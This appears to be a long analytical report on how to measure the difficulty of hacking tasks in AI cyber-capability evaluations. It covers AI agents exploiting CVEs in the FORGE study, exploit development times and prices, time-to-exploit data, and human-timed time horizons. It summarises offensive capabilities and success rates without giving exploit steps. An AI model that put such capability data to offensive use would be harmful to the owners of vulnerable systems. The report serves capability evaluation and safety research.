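Shaikh (2026) made such a comparison on a large scale with FORGE, a system of AI agents that attacked 603 CVEs in open-source web software and libraries. For each CVE, one agent collected public information, including the patch and any known exploits. A second agent wrote a small web application around the real vulnerable package, a third planned the attack, and a fourth carried it out. The agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5. After each action, a judging step rated the evidence on a four-level scale.

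| Outcome | What it means | CVEs |
|---|---|---|
| No application | The agents could not build or deploy the test application | 179 |
| L0, no evidence | The attack had no visible effect | 15 |
| L1, triggered | The attacker's input activated the vulnerable function | 81 |
| L2, exploited | Significant impact, such as stolen data | 295 |
| L3, compromised | Full compromise, such as running commands and seeing the output | 33 |

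The agents reached at least L1 on 409 of the 603 CVEs (67.8%), at an average cost of $1.50 per CVE. Shaikh then compared the results across EPSS bands and found almost no difference.

| EPSS score | CVEs on which the agents reached at least L1 |
|---|---|
| Below 0.1% | 68.6% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 68.0% |
| 1% to 10% | 67.7% |
| 10% or more | 62.5% |

The lower rate in the top band means little, because the band contains only about 32 CVEs and two more successes would have brought it level with the rest. Shaikh describes success rates as equally flat across CVSS bands but doesn't give the figures. The correlation between a CVE's score and the level the agents reached was 0.06 for EPSS and 0.02 for CVSS, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means identical rankings. Neither correlation differed significantly from zero.

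The flat 68% success rate mostly reflects how often the agents could build the test application, so it is weak evidence that both scores are useless as difficulty anchors. In 179 of the 194 failures, the agents had no working application to attack. When they did have one, they reached L1 in 96.5% of cases. Build failures varied greatly by programming language. Building failed for 74% of the CVEs in Rust and 6% of those in PHP. Among the applications that worked, there were only 15 failed attacks that any score could have predicted.

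The higher levels vary more, but they measure damage rather than effort. Shaikh also capped some types of flaw at L2 because full compromise was impossible. The number of turns an agent needed would be a closer measure of effort, but the paper does not break it down by EPSS or CVSS band.

The conditions were also very favourable to the attacker. The applications had no logins, rate limits or firewalls, displayed error messages that a real site would normally hide, and contained user records for the agent to steal. When the attacking agent stopped making progress, the system gave it guidance. L1 is also a low threshold, since the agent only has to trigger the flaw. Shaikh excluded 37 CVEs involving memory corruption in native C and C++ code, where turning a crash into control of the program can be a large part of the work.

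Success in a generated application is weak evidence about the original software. FORGE drew its CVEs from the dataset of an earlier system, CVE-GENIE, which rebuilds the original project and checks for a flag. FORGE reached at least L1 on 71.8% of the CVEs that CVE-GENIE had reproduced and on 63.4% of those where CVE-GENIE had failed. The two systems mostly failed on different CVEs. CVE-GENIE's failures are also an imperfect measure of difficulty, since they include 110 cases where setup failed and 198 where the system hit a time or cost limit.

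FORGE shows that a low EPSS score does not mean a flaw is hard to trigger. Of the 409 CVEs on which the agents succeeded, 389 had scores below 10%, and the agents did as well on the CVEs that attackers were least likely to target as on the others. It is still unknown whether either score predicts how much work it takes to attack the original software with its defences in place.

### EPSS as a measure of relevance

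EPSS is more defensible as a measure of how much a vulnerability matters in practice than as a measure of difficulty. The published argument for using it this way is about patching. CERT/CC explains how organisations can use EPSS percentiles to adjust how urgently they patch. According to Empirical Security, Anthropic has recommended EPSS to security teams that expect AI to bring a surge of vulnerabilities.

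Empirical Security's *Benchmarking LLMs on the Vulnerability Prioritization Task* uses EPSS in a test of AI forecasting rather than hacking. The company sampled 50,000 CVEs across the range of EPSS scores and asked three language models, all now old, to estimate each CVE's chance of exploitation. A defender who could fix only 10% of CVEs would cover about 80% of the CVEs that attackers targeted by following EPSS, compared with about 35% by following the best of the models, Gemini 2.5. Empirical Security has a commercial interest in EPSS, but the result supports using the scores to identify the flaws that attackers target.

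None of these sources weights hacking tasks by EPSS. There is some case for doing so, because an agent that can exploit the flaws attackers are likely to use is a more immediate concern than one that can exploit flaws nobody targets. But EPSS is trained on attackers' past choices, and attackers may choose differently in future. Jacobs and colleagues suggest that attackers might turn to low-scoring vulnerabilities if defenders neglect them, though they had seen no evidence of this. AI could have the same effect by lowering the cost of writing exploits, which could make it worthwhile to attack obscure software that never justified a specialist's time.

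## Development times and prices of real exploits

The ideal measure of an exploit's difficulty would be the number of hours a person of known skill spent developing it, but exploit developers rarely publish this. The available figures mostly measure one of three durations: from finding a flaw to having a reliable exploit, from disclosure to the first public exploit code, or from disclosure to the first observed attack. Only the first measures effort, and the main public study of it counts calendar days instead of hours worked.

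### The RAND study of zero-day exploits

*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the US research organisation RAND, examined records of 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016. The exploits targeted zero-day vulnerabilities, here meaning flaws with no public fix. Nearly all the exploits came from one private group of developers, which the study calls BUSBY.

The researchers measured development time from the date a developer found the flaw and judged it worth exploiting to the date of the first reliable, fully working exploit. The dates came mostly from code repositories and the developers' notes, and in a few cases from memory. For the 159 exploits with a known development time, the median was 22 days, the shortest was one day, and the longest was 955. Almost a third took a week or less, 71% took at most 31 days, and 10% took more than 90.

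The long development times partly reflect waiting. A developer who made no quick progress might set a flaw aside for months, until a customer asked for an exploit or the vendor fixed another bug that was in the way. The two longest cases took two years or more because of reliability problems. The dates are also rough. When the records gave only the month of discovery, Ablon and Bogart assumed the first day of the month, which could lengthen the recorded development time by as much as 30 days, more than the median.

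The 22 days don't include the time spent searching for the flaw. Ablon and Bogart asked six developers, teams and other people in the business how long that takes, and the answers ranged from two weeks to three months, with an average of about a month. Searches could take much longer, and one group had been examining the same product for 18 months.

The figure also covers only successful exploits. About 14% of the entries never got past a proof of concept. In roughly half of those, the developers lacked a capability or condition the exploit needed, and in the rest they already had enough exploits for the same software. A benchmark built from randomly chosen CVEs would include many flaws this group would have skipped, so the median for its tasks could be much higher.

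BUSBY's developers were also specialists who could reuse parts of earlier exploits, so a competent newcomer might have needed far longer. But most hacking tests require less than the developers' customers did. An agent usually passes if its exploit works once, whereas customers wanted exploits that worked reliably, sometimes on several versions of the software, and some developers tested each configuration about 1,000 times.

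An evaluator can't use the study to look up the development time for a particular task. Ablon and Bogart compared development times by type of vulnerability, platform, type of source code and class of exploit, but found that none of these indicated whether an exploit would be quick or slow to develop. The sample may have been too small to reveal a difference. The study does support a rough estimate that professionals of that period typically needed days or weeks to turn a promising flaw into a reliable exploit.

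### Hours spent reproducing known exploits

CVE-Bench uses a better unit, reporting 5 to 24 person-hours per vulnerability, but those hours don't measure an attacker's work. Zhu and colleagues knew from published descriptions that each flaw existed and roughly where it was, and they ran the vulnerable application on their own machines. An attacker may have to find a site that runs the affected version and get past its defences without being noticed.

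Building a benchmark also involves some work that an attack does not. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes similar work in turning bug bounty reports, which are researchers' accounts of flaws that companies paid them to disclose, into a benchmark. The instructions in these reports were often missing steps. After reproducing a flaw by hand, the team still had to turn the steps into a program that ran reliably in the test environment.

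CVE-Bench covers web applications, whereas about half of the RAND exploits whose type is reported relied on memory corruption, which can require quite different work. The gap between 24 hours and 22 days therefore doesn't show that a published description saves three weeks.

### From disclosure to public exploit code

Public exploit code is much easier to count than the time spent developing it. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020) covers 75,807 vulnerabilities over six years and reports that two common exploit repositories had public exploits for 3,164 of them. The median exploit appeared two days after the vulnerability was published, but the mean was 91 days because some appeared very late.

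The two-day delay reflects when the code was published, not how long it took to write. A researcher who reports a flaw may already have an exploit and be waiting for the vendor's fix, as Davidson presumably was with React2Shell. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that some vendors postpone publishing a CVE to give customers time to update. This shortens the measured delay, or even makes it negative, even if no one develops the exploit any faster.

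The absence of public exploit code doesn't show that a vulnerability is hard to exploit either, because researchers choose what to work on and have little reason to write exploits for software that hardly anyone uses. Householder and colleagues found exploits within a year for only about 4% of CVEs. The *2026 VulnCheck Exploit Intelligence Report* (Condon, Baines and Black, 2026) found that eight of the ten CVEs with the most public exploits in 2025 were in open-source projects. It notes that open-source code is easy to obtain, while commercial software can be hard to get.

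Attackers also keep working exploits to themselves. According to Condon and colleagues, a third of the 2025 vulnerabilities that ransomware groups are known to have used still had no public or commercial exploit in January 2026. A test builder who treated the lack of available exploit code as a sign of difficulty would put these flaws in the hardest category, although criminals had evidently exploited them. Public descriptions can also understate what a flaw allows. In one case in the RAND study, a CVE entry described a flaw as only able to crash or block a service, while BUSBY was privately using it to gain higher privileges.

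Public exploit code is now far more common, at least by the count of VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploitation. By the end of 2025, 26% of that year's CVEs had proof-of-concept code or published exploit details. This is not directly comparable with the earlier 4%, because VulnCheck uses many more sources and also counts details without code. Its count also includes AI-generated code, much of which does not work or is fake, and VulnCheck (2026) attributes part of the recent growth to it. The measured time to the first *apparent* exploit would therefore fall even if working exploits were not arriving faster.

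### From disclosure to the first observed attack

Figures for "time to exploit" usually measure how soon attackers use a flaw, and they vary widely between the main sources. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that Mandiant, Google's security business, estimated a mean of minus 7 days for 2025. TechRadar's *Forget zero-days* gives the security company Flashpoint's average for the same year as 44 days. VulnCheck's median for 2025 was 120 days.

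Google measures time-to-exploit from the release of the patch and includes flaws that attackers used before there was one, so the average can be negative and doesn't show how long an exploit takes to write. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* gives the earlier values as 63 days in 2018 and minus 1 day in 2024. Zero-days have a large effect on such an average. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a post on Google's security forum, counts 97 zero-days among the 138 exploited vulnerabilities in Mandiant's 2023 data. Attackers had finished their exploits for those 97 before the patches were released, and outsiders don't know when the work began.

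Flashpoint's sample draws on CISA's catalogue as well as the company's own data, and more than 80% of the exploited flaws Flashpoint tracked over the past four years already had a fix or were publicly known. A sample with fewer zero-days, like this one, will have a longer average delay.

VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) gives the full distribution of times from a CVE's publication to the earliest evidence of exploitation, for vulnerabilities first identified as exploited in each period.

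| Time from CVE publication to first known exploitation | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Less than a day, or before publication | 254 | 114 |
| 1–31 days | 80 | 75 |
| 32–365 days | 228 | 156 |
| 1–2 years | 92 | 56 |
| 2–4 years | 117 | 37 |
| More than 4 years | 111 | 55 |
| CVE not yet published | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 884 | 495 |

In the first half of 2026, 55 vulnerabilities had been public for more than four years before anyone recorded an attack. Attackers probably weren't working on them all that time. They may have had easier or more valuable targets, or they may have used the flaws for years without being caught. According to CPO Magazine's report on Mandiant's 2023 data, attacks often don't follow quickly after disclosure because an exploit can be difficult even when its details are known, and because some flaws are worth too little to experienced attackers. An evaluator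 can't tell from the delay alone which of these reasons applies.

The starting date is also uncertain. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026), VulnCheck researcher Patrick Garrity acknowledges that the CVE date only approximates when people learn about a flaw.

### What a price includes

Prices might be a better measure of effort, because a developer would presumably charge more for an exploit expected to take months than for one expected to take an afternoon. Prices can be roughly compared with the labour costs estimated in the RAND study. Ablon and Bogart assumed a salary of $150,000, added 40% for the employer's other costs, and allowed about a month to find a flaw and 22 days to exploit it. Labour came to about $30,000 per exploit, including roughly $12,700 for exploit development. They did not count failed attempts,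 which could raise the true cost considerably.

Most exploits sold to governments at the time cost between $50,000 and $100,000, and some cost up to $300,000. Ablon and Bogart conclude that most of the price comes from an exploit's value to buyers and the lack of supply, not from labour. They cite the roughly $1 million the FBI reportedly paid for a way into a locked iPhone, a price probably driven up by high demand. Published prices are also unreliable, since brokers and developers often exaggerate them to influence the market.

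Companies that buy reports of flaws in their own software pay much less. The average on bug bounty platforms was between $300 and $650 per vulnerability. Much of the difference is because these companies often want only a description of the flaw, while governments buy reliable exploits. Even when buyers want the same thing, the payment depends on how much damage the flaw allows and how many other flaws are known in that software, as well as how hard it was to find.

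BountyBench uses bug bounties as a measure of economic value. Its 40 vulnerabilities come from 25 real software systems, and each earned its finder between $10 and $30,485. Zhang and colleagues took a company's payment for a flaw as evidence that the flaw mattered, so they chose flaws that companies had paid for. They don't treat a large award as a sign of a hard task. They vary the difficulty by changing how much information the agent receives.

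In the early results, the best agent at finding vulnerabilities succeeded on five of 40 tasks (12.5%), for a total of $3,720. If it had also found the flaw with the largest award, its success rate would have risen only to 15%, but its dollar total would have increased about ninefold. The dollar total is useful for estimating what an agent's work is worth to a company, but it is a much weaker measure of skill because one unusually valuable bug can outweigh all the others.

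The awards also pay for work other than exploitation. Companies pay researchers for disclosing flaws and sometimes for fixing them, work that corresponds to BountyBench's "detect" and "patch" tasks. In its "exploit" tasks, the agent does what the company's own staff would do to check a report, so that work has no separate market price.

Google's v8CTF programme pays $10,000 to the first researcher who submits a working exploit for a flaw in the deployed version of V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, even if the flaw is already public. The product and the buyer are always the same, which removes some of the problems with bounties. But the reward is also always the same, so it doesn't indicate which flaws are harder to exploit. *EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) builds a benchmark from 41 V8 flaws, all of which carried the same $10,000 reward.

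A claimed reward suggests that at least one person thought the work was worth doing for $10,000 and whatever reputation came with it. An unclaimed reward is harder to interpret, because the work might be very difficult, or researchers might have a better offer from another buyer or fear that somebody else will submit first.

### Missing data on sandbox escapes

No public dataset appears to record how long real sandbox escapes took to develop. Five of BUSBY's exploits targeted virtual machines or hypervisors, the software that keeps virtual machines separate, but Ablon and Bogart do not give development times for those five alone. They say that buyers pay more for an exploit that escapes a sandbox, but do not say how much more.

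The V8 reward is relevant because a full exploit has to escape the engine's heap sandbox, which is meant to contain memory corruption inside V8. But the reward is a single price for the whole exploit, and it doesn't show how long the escape took to develop. Attack data don't provide development times either. Condon and colleagues found that ransomware groups used hypervisor flaws more heavily than state-sponsored attackers did, which shows where these groups see value but not how long they worked on the exploits.

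For container escapes, nobody has published a set of real development times to check SandboxEscapeBench's expert estimates against.

### Whether AI has made the old times obsolete

The RAND exploits date from before language models could help to write them, and the software has changed too. Around 2007, vendors' defences made stack overflows, one kind of memory flaw, harder to exploit, so developers turned to heap overflows, another kind. By 2010 vendors had strengthened the defences against heap overflows as well. BUSBY's development times for memory-corruption exploits did not change over these years. That could mean the defences added little work, but the developers may also have moved to whatever was still practical. Because the times cover only finished exploits, the median could have stayed stable even if the software had become much harder to exploit.

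There is good evidence that AI can now do some of this work. On Lee and Brumley's benchmark, Claude Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 18 of the 41 V8 flaws when given the patch. A professional with such a model could presumably spend less time on similar exploits. FORGE's low cost per CVE suggests the same for simpler web flaws, at least under FORGE's easy test conditions.

The attack data show no comparable change so far. Kutscher writes that Mandiant does not consider 2025 the year when breaches were the direct result of AI. *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) reports that the median time to exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. But the share of flaws exploited on or before the day of publication fell from about 29% to 23%, and about 200 CVEs were exploited within 31 days of publication, in line with 196 in 2024 and 194 in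 2025.

The median fell partly because a smaller share of the newly exploited vulnerabilities were old. In 2025, 36% had been public for more than a year, compared with 30% in the first half of 2026. This shift can lower the median even if attackers exploit new vulnerabilities no faster than before.

Garrity also looked at 1,061 vulnerabilities found with AI assistance and confirmed attacks on 14 of them (1.3%), close to the rate for all vulnerabilities in that half-year. This is reasonable evidence that AI-discovered flaws are not especially likely to be exploited, but we can learn almost nothing from it about how long an exploit takes to write. The data also stop in June 2026, and Garrity warns that evidence of exploitation often appears long after a CVE is published.

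AI has therefore probably shortened development for some exploits, but we can't tell by how much from these datasets because they don't record how long people work with and without it. The 22-day median is still a fair comparison for claims that a model automates what specialists once did by hand. But many attackers now have their own AI tools, so the median is a poor baseline for measuring how much the model adds to attackers' abilities.

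## Timing human experts on the test tasks

Records of real exploits rarely include how many hours the work took, but testers can measure this for the test tasks by timing human professionals on them. The professionals and the AI agent then have the same target, information and goal. The method also works for contest problems and misconfigured containers, which have no CVE.

Evaluators can also use human times to express a model's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working hours, that the model completes at a stated success rate. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, developed the method for software engineering, and several groups have since applied it to hacking.

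### From human hours to a time horizon

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR estimated human completion times for 228 tasks. METR recruited software engineers and typically timed about four attempts at each task. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives very slow ones less weight than an ordinary average would. For example, successes after one hour and four hours give a human time of two hours instead of two and a half. Failed attempts don't count, so a task that most people fail can look shorter than it is. METR used an expert's estimate for the 29% of tasks that had no usable measurement, in some cases because too few people succeeded.

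The AI then attempts each task several times, with the same instructions and the same automatic scoring. METR's original method fits a logistic curve to each model's results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here p is the model's chance of success and t is the human time. A higher α means a more capable model, and β sets how fast its chances fall as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from two minutes to four lowers the odds of success by the same factor as going from two hours to four. To find a time horizon, the analyst picks a success rate and solves for t. At 50% the left side is zero, so the horizon is 2 to the power of α/β.

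AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task, has an 80% horizon of 16 minutes on hacking tasks. The model should therefore solve about four in five tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble the ones AISI uses. An 80% success rate means odds of 4 to 1. Suppose, for illustration, that each doubling of task length halves those odds. They would fall to 2 to 1 at 32 minutes and 1 to 1 at 64 minutes, so the model's 50% horizon would be about an hour.

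The gap between time horizons at different success rates is much larger when success falls slowly with task length. *Import AI 452* (Clark, 2026) summarises an MIT study of text-based office work in which the leading models of late 2025 succeeded 50% of the time on tasks that take a person a week, and 70% of the time on tasks that take an hour. A time horizon therefore means little unless its success rate is also given.

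As *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) points out, a three-hour horizon doesn't mean that an agent can work unattended for three hours, and METR ignores how long the AI takes.

At the task length that marks its 50% horizon, a model tends to solve some tasks reliably and fail others reliably, rather than having an even chance on each. Nguyen and Fithian found that when an AI attempted the same task repeatedly, all its attempts had the same outcome in 83% of cases. The figure would have been about 60% if the attempts had been independent, with the success rates from the fitted curve. An attacker who retries a failed task will therefore gain less than if each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success.

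### Whose hours count

Cybench's first solve times come from the original contests, so the benchmark's builders didn't have to time anyone themselves. Peters (2025) used these times in *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity*, an early attempt to apply METR's method to hacking. He acknowledged that contestants usually work in teams and may tackle problems in parallel or one after another. A first solve time of one hour could therefore represent several person-hours of work, or include time the team spent on other problems.

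A reader of the study raised a more serious objection, that a first solve time reflects the fastest group rather than a typical expert. Peters agreed. He had also used these times as his main reference point for estimating other contest tasks, and he thought this could largely explain why his horizons were so much shorter than METR's. Treating a first solve time as a typical professional's time underrates the model.

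The time a person needs to solve a task can vary severalfold with skill. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026), a study of people learning to solve contest problems, reports that one problem took beginners an average of 3 hours, intermediate players 1.7 hours and experts 37 minutes. Even among the experts, the standard deviation was 32 minutes, nearly as large as the average.

AI 2027's *Security Forecast* defines its "hacking horizon" by how long a top professional team of five would take, rather than an individual. One hour on that scale could represent up to five hours of expert labour.

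Palisade Research, which studies AI agents' capabilities, used a much broader group. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) analysed a contest held over several days in March 2025, with 62 challenges and 8,129 registered human teams. The clock started when a participant first downloaded a challenge's files or started its target system, and stopped when they submitted the flag. This excludes the time before a team opens a challenge but presumably includes meals and sleep.

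The best AI agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges, and Petrov and Volkov estimated a 50% horizon of about one hour of a median participant's effort. The entrants ranged from casual players to professionals, so Petrov and Volkov repeated the calculation with different shares of the top teams counted as "experts". The results were of a similar order of magnitude, which supports the one-hour figure as a rough estimate but allows for severalfold differences.

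In a smaller contest that month, some human teams kept pace with the AI agents. When Petrov and Volkov asked how, the players credited their long contest experience and familiarity with the standard techniques. A security professional who doesn't play in contests would probably have needed longer, even with the same general knowledge of security.

A contest also yields human pass rates, the share of people or teams that solve each task. PACEbench, another hacking benchmark, uses them to measure difficulty, and its tasks range from 30% to 86%. Pass rates count the failures that average solve times leave out, but they depend on which teams are counted. In the larger Palisade contest, only 3,994 of the registered teams solved at least one challenge. A challenge that 1,000 teams solved would have a pass rate of 12% among all registered teams and 25% among those 3,994.

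Pass rates are also uninformative when almost everyone fails. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that both novices and fairly technical users rarely solved the harder contest problems in its study, while AI agents solved each of them in under an hour. A pass rate among non-experts on such problems can't distinguish a task that takes a professional an afternoon from one that takes a week.

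Lyptus Research, an AI safety organisation, recruited professionals specifically to time them on the test tasks. Its recruitment notice, *Cybersecurity Experts, AI Time-Horizons*, offered paid work on tasks that matched each person's skills. The study extends one by Peters, who listed the weaknesses of his first version: one attempt per task, human times that relied heavily on AI assistance, and long tasks that all came from contests. According to Clark, the Lyptus dataset has 291 tasks, with records of completed attempts and with time estimates that ten offensive security professionals calibrated. With only ten people for 291 tasks, many of the times are probably estimates based on a smaller number of timed attempts.

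AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks in its narrow cyber suite, a collection of self-contained problems in skills such as reverse engineering and web exploitation. For the rest, it uses experts' estimates, which it says could be too high or too low.

Cost makes it hard to collect better timing data. Trinity's *Calling for top cyber talent*, a notice for a Stanford study of expert hackers, offers $2,000 for about ten hours. At that rate, four attempts at a 12-hour task would cost about $9,600, and failed attempts would yield no completion times.

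### Horizons for hacking tasks

The published horizons differ widely, even for models released within months of each other.

| Source | AI tested | Source of human times | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov and Volkov | Agents in a March 2025 contest | Contest participants | About 1 hour at 50% |
| Peters | Best models of mid-2025 | First solve times and AI-assisted estimates | 6 minutes at 50% |
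| AISI | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Timed experts and expert estimates | 16 minutes at 80% |
| Lyptus, as reported by Clark | GPT-5.3 Codex and Claude Opus 4.6 | Estimates calibrated by ten professionals | 3.1 and 3.2 hours at 50% |

The first two estimates differ tenfold, although both describe the AI of the first half of 2025. Much of the difference probably comes from which people were used for comparison, since Peters relied on the fastest teams. The agents differed too. In the Palisade contest, outside teams competed to get the best performance from their agents, and the developers of the winning agent had spent about 500 hours on it.

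Treating Peters' 6 minutes and the Lyptus study's 3.1 hours as points on one trend would also be a mistake. The increase is 31-fold, or about five doublings, in well under a year. At the 5.7-month doubling time that Lyptus estimated for recent models, five doublings would take more than two years, so most of the apparent jump is probably due to changes in the tasks, the human times and the number of attempts.

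Within one study, the trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. If every human time in a suite were twice the true value, every horizon would be too, but the doubling time would stay the same. The doubling time would also be wrong if the proportional errors grew with task length, as they might when testers time the short tasks and estimate the long ones.

Even so, estimates of the trend have changed a lot. Lyptus found a doubling time of 9.8 months for models released since 2019, compared with the 5.7 months for those since 2024. AISI estimated 8 months in November 2025 and 4.7 months in February 2026. AISI's first rate would lengthen horizons almost threefold in a year, and its second almost sixfold. Leaving out any single model moved the newer estimate only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months, and AISI calculated a similar 4.2 months from METR's software tasks. Claude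 Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either of AISI's trends implied.

The token budget can matter as much as the choice of model. Lyptus measured a horizon of 3.1 hours for GPT-5.3 Codex with a budget of 2 million tokens per task. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that its horizon was 10.5 hours with 10 million tokens. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, a gain of that size would otherwise take about ten months.

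AISI keeps a 2.5-million-token limit and a simple agent so that it can compare models over time, and it concedes that this understates what the models can do. A time horizon measured this way is a reasonable basis for a trend, but it isn't an upper bound on what a well-funded attacker could get from the model.

### Running out of long tasks

AISI also uses the limit because without it, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon. Locating the 80% point requires tasks long enough that the model starts to fail, and AISI's suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more. Even with the limit, Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt, and it solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit.

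Six tasks would be a small sample even if the models found them difficult. AISI notes that a larger set might include long tasks that AI finds easier or harder than these, which would raise or lower the estimate. AISI also has few human timings for these six, so the horizons of the strongest models depend on the part of the suite with the weakest human data.

The other main sources of human times have the same problem. Peters reports that by late 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 solved about 82% of a subset of Cybench on its first attempt, which leaves few tasks to distinguish it from a better model. *The Customer Is the Builder* explains that METR excludes models with a 50% horizon above 16 hours when fitting its trend. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR's plot of horizons ended with Claude Mythos in May 2026, and they think it would be hard to extend the test beyond its longest tasks, which take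 people up to 30 hours.

Some later comparisons don't use human hours. Later in 2026, for example, AISI grouped 70 of its narrow tasks by skill level. On these tasks, GLM-5.2, a model with downloadable weights, performed about as well as leading models released four months earlier.

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into a single index of ability. On this index, Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, and GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. An index like this can include tests that no human has been timed on, but it compares models only with each other, so it can't show that a model does expert-level work.

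### Whether human time predicts difficulty for AI

Time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks that take people longer are harder for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's data by replacing the straight-line relationship in METR's formula with a flexible curve. Human time predicted AI difficulty well across the whole suite. But the curve was nearly flat between about 2 and 30 minutes, so a task that took people half an hour was hardly more difficult for AI than one that took three minutes.

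Raising a model's horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's plot. The flexible curve also predicted results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the straight line did, and it moved some models' horizons outside METR's original 95% confidence intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian studied mostly software tasks, and AISI's hacking tasks may behave differently. If they behave the same way, Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16-minute horizon falls in the flat range, where a small change in ability could move the horizon by many minutes.

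The relationship may also not hold for longer tasks or in other fields. Nguyen and Fithian point out that it could become flat or steep again beyond the range METR has tested. When METR tried its method on video understanding, human time was only weakly related to whether AI succeeded. For hacking, the contest comparison in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* showed that people and agents struggle with different problems. AISI accepts this point and calls horizons "inexact predictors of performance".

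AISI nevertheless defends timing people, arguing that it measures difficulty more objectively than the alternatives. This is convincing for the tasks it has timed, because a measured time doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the task and, unlike a CVSS or EPSS score, reflects the work involved. But AISI lacks timings for most of the suite. For those tasks, the "human time" is an expert's estimate in hours, which is no more objective than any other rating.

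### Inferring human times from model results

Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, try to avoid the cost of timing people by inferring human times from the results of AI models. Their method first estimates how hard each task is for AI, using a standard formula from educational testing:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

P is the chance that a model solves the task, θ is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and a is how sharply the task separates strong models from weak ones. The method estimates θ, b and a from a large table of successes and failures on several benchmarks. A task that only the strongest models solve gets a high b.

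These difficulty values have no natural unit, so Liu and colleagues matched them to METR's human times with a straight line:

log(human time) = slope × b + intercept

The line explained 81% of the variation in the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks, and each extra unit of difficulty corresponded to about 2.26 times as much human work. It was then used to predict human times for other benchmarks, including Cybench. For 92.3% of the Cybench tasks analysed, the prediction was between half and twice the first solve time, but the predictions explained only 45% of the variation.

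The close match with first solve times is a little suspicious. METR's times come from people with relevant knowledge but no special preparation, while first solve times come from the fastest team in a contest. If those teams are much faster than typical professionals, accurate predictions of professional time should usually be longer than the first solve times. Perhaps contest problems are easier for AI than METR tasks that take people equally long, and the two differences happened to cancel out. Liu and colleagues also asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate expert times directly, and marked them down for consistently overestimating. Those longer estimates might be more accurate for a typical professional.

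Liu and colleagues also left out every Cybench task that no model had solved, because the method can't reliably estimate difficulty when every result is a failure. The exclusion is statistically sound, but it means the method produced no predictions for the hardest tasks, which testers most need to place on a scale.

The straight line is also questionable. If tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, as Nguyen and Fithian found, BRIDGE will predict similar times for them even where the real times differ by a factor of ten.

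BRIDGE is also partly circular. Liu and colleagues took their time scale from METR's human data, and their argument for the straight line starts from METR's finding that horizons grow exponentially. They describe their finding that horizons double about every six months as independent support for METR's trend, but the agreement in hours is much weaker evidence than that. Their results do show that models' successes and failures follow a consistent order of difficulty across benchmarks.

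For hacking tests, the circularity matters most when difficulty for AI and difficulty for humans diverge. Suppose that models became very good at a kind of exploit that still takes specialists a week. Most models would solve those tasks, so BRIDGE would rate them as easy and predict a short human completion time. An evaluator who relied on that prediction would not see that the models could now do a week of expert work.

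## Expert ratings of difficulty and how they fared in sandbox-escape tests

A specialist who knows the solution to a hacking task can rate its difficulty without anyone attempting it. This takes much less effort than timing people, and the specialist can rate a week-long task as easily as a short one. But ratings are subjective, so two specialists who both call a task "hard" may mean quite different things.

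Irregular designed SOLVE (Scoring Obstacle Levels in Vulnerabilities & Exploits) to make these opinions more comparable. It released version 0.5 in 2025 and describes SOLVE as a framework for making judgements, not as an objective score.

### How SOLVE scores a task

A judge using SOLVE divides a task into reading the code, finding the flaw and writing the exploit, and scores each part from 0 to 10. A fourth score covers any specialised knowledge the solver needs.

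| Component | What the judge considers |
|---|---|
| Code analysis | How long, readable and complex the code is, and how much of it an attacker can reach |
| Vulnerability discovery | How complicated the flaws are, how many kinds there are, and how many parts of the system they involve |
| Exploit development | How complex the exploit is, how many techniques it needs, and how hard it is to deliver to the target |
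| Expert knowledge | How much the solver must know about a special field, such as cryptography |

A formula then combines the four scores into one, also from 0 to 10. It is a version of the smooth maximum, a function whose result stays close to the largest input. Suppose a task has short, readable code and an obvious flaw but an extremely difficult exploit, and the judge scores its components 1, 1, 9 and 1. Their average is 3, which would put the task among the beginners' exercises, but a smooth maximum gives a score close to 9. The higher score makes sense because a solver who can't write the exploit will fail the task, however easy the other parts are.

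Irregular suggests four difficulty bands. A newcomer can solve tasks that score below 4, and an experienced researcher can solve those from 4.0 to 6.9. Tasks from 7.0 to 8.9 are labelled "hard" and need an expert, while those at 9.0 or above are labelled "expert" and need top skills. A claim that a model "solves expert-level exploits" could refer to either of the top two bands, so readers need the scores as well as the label.

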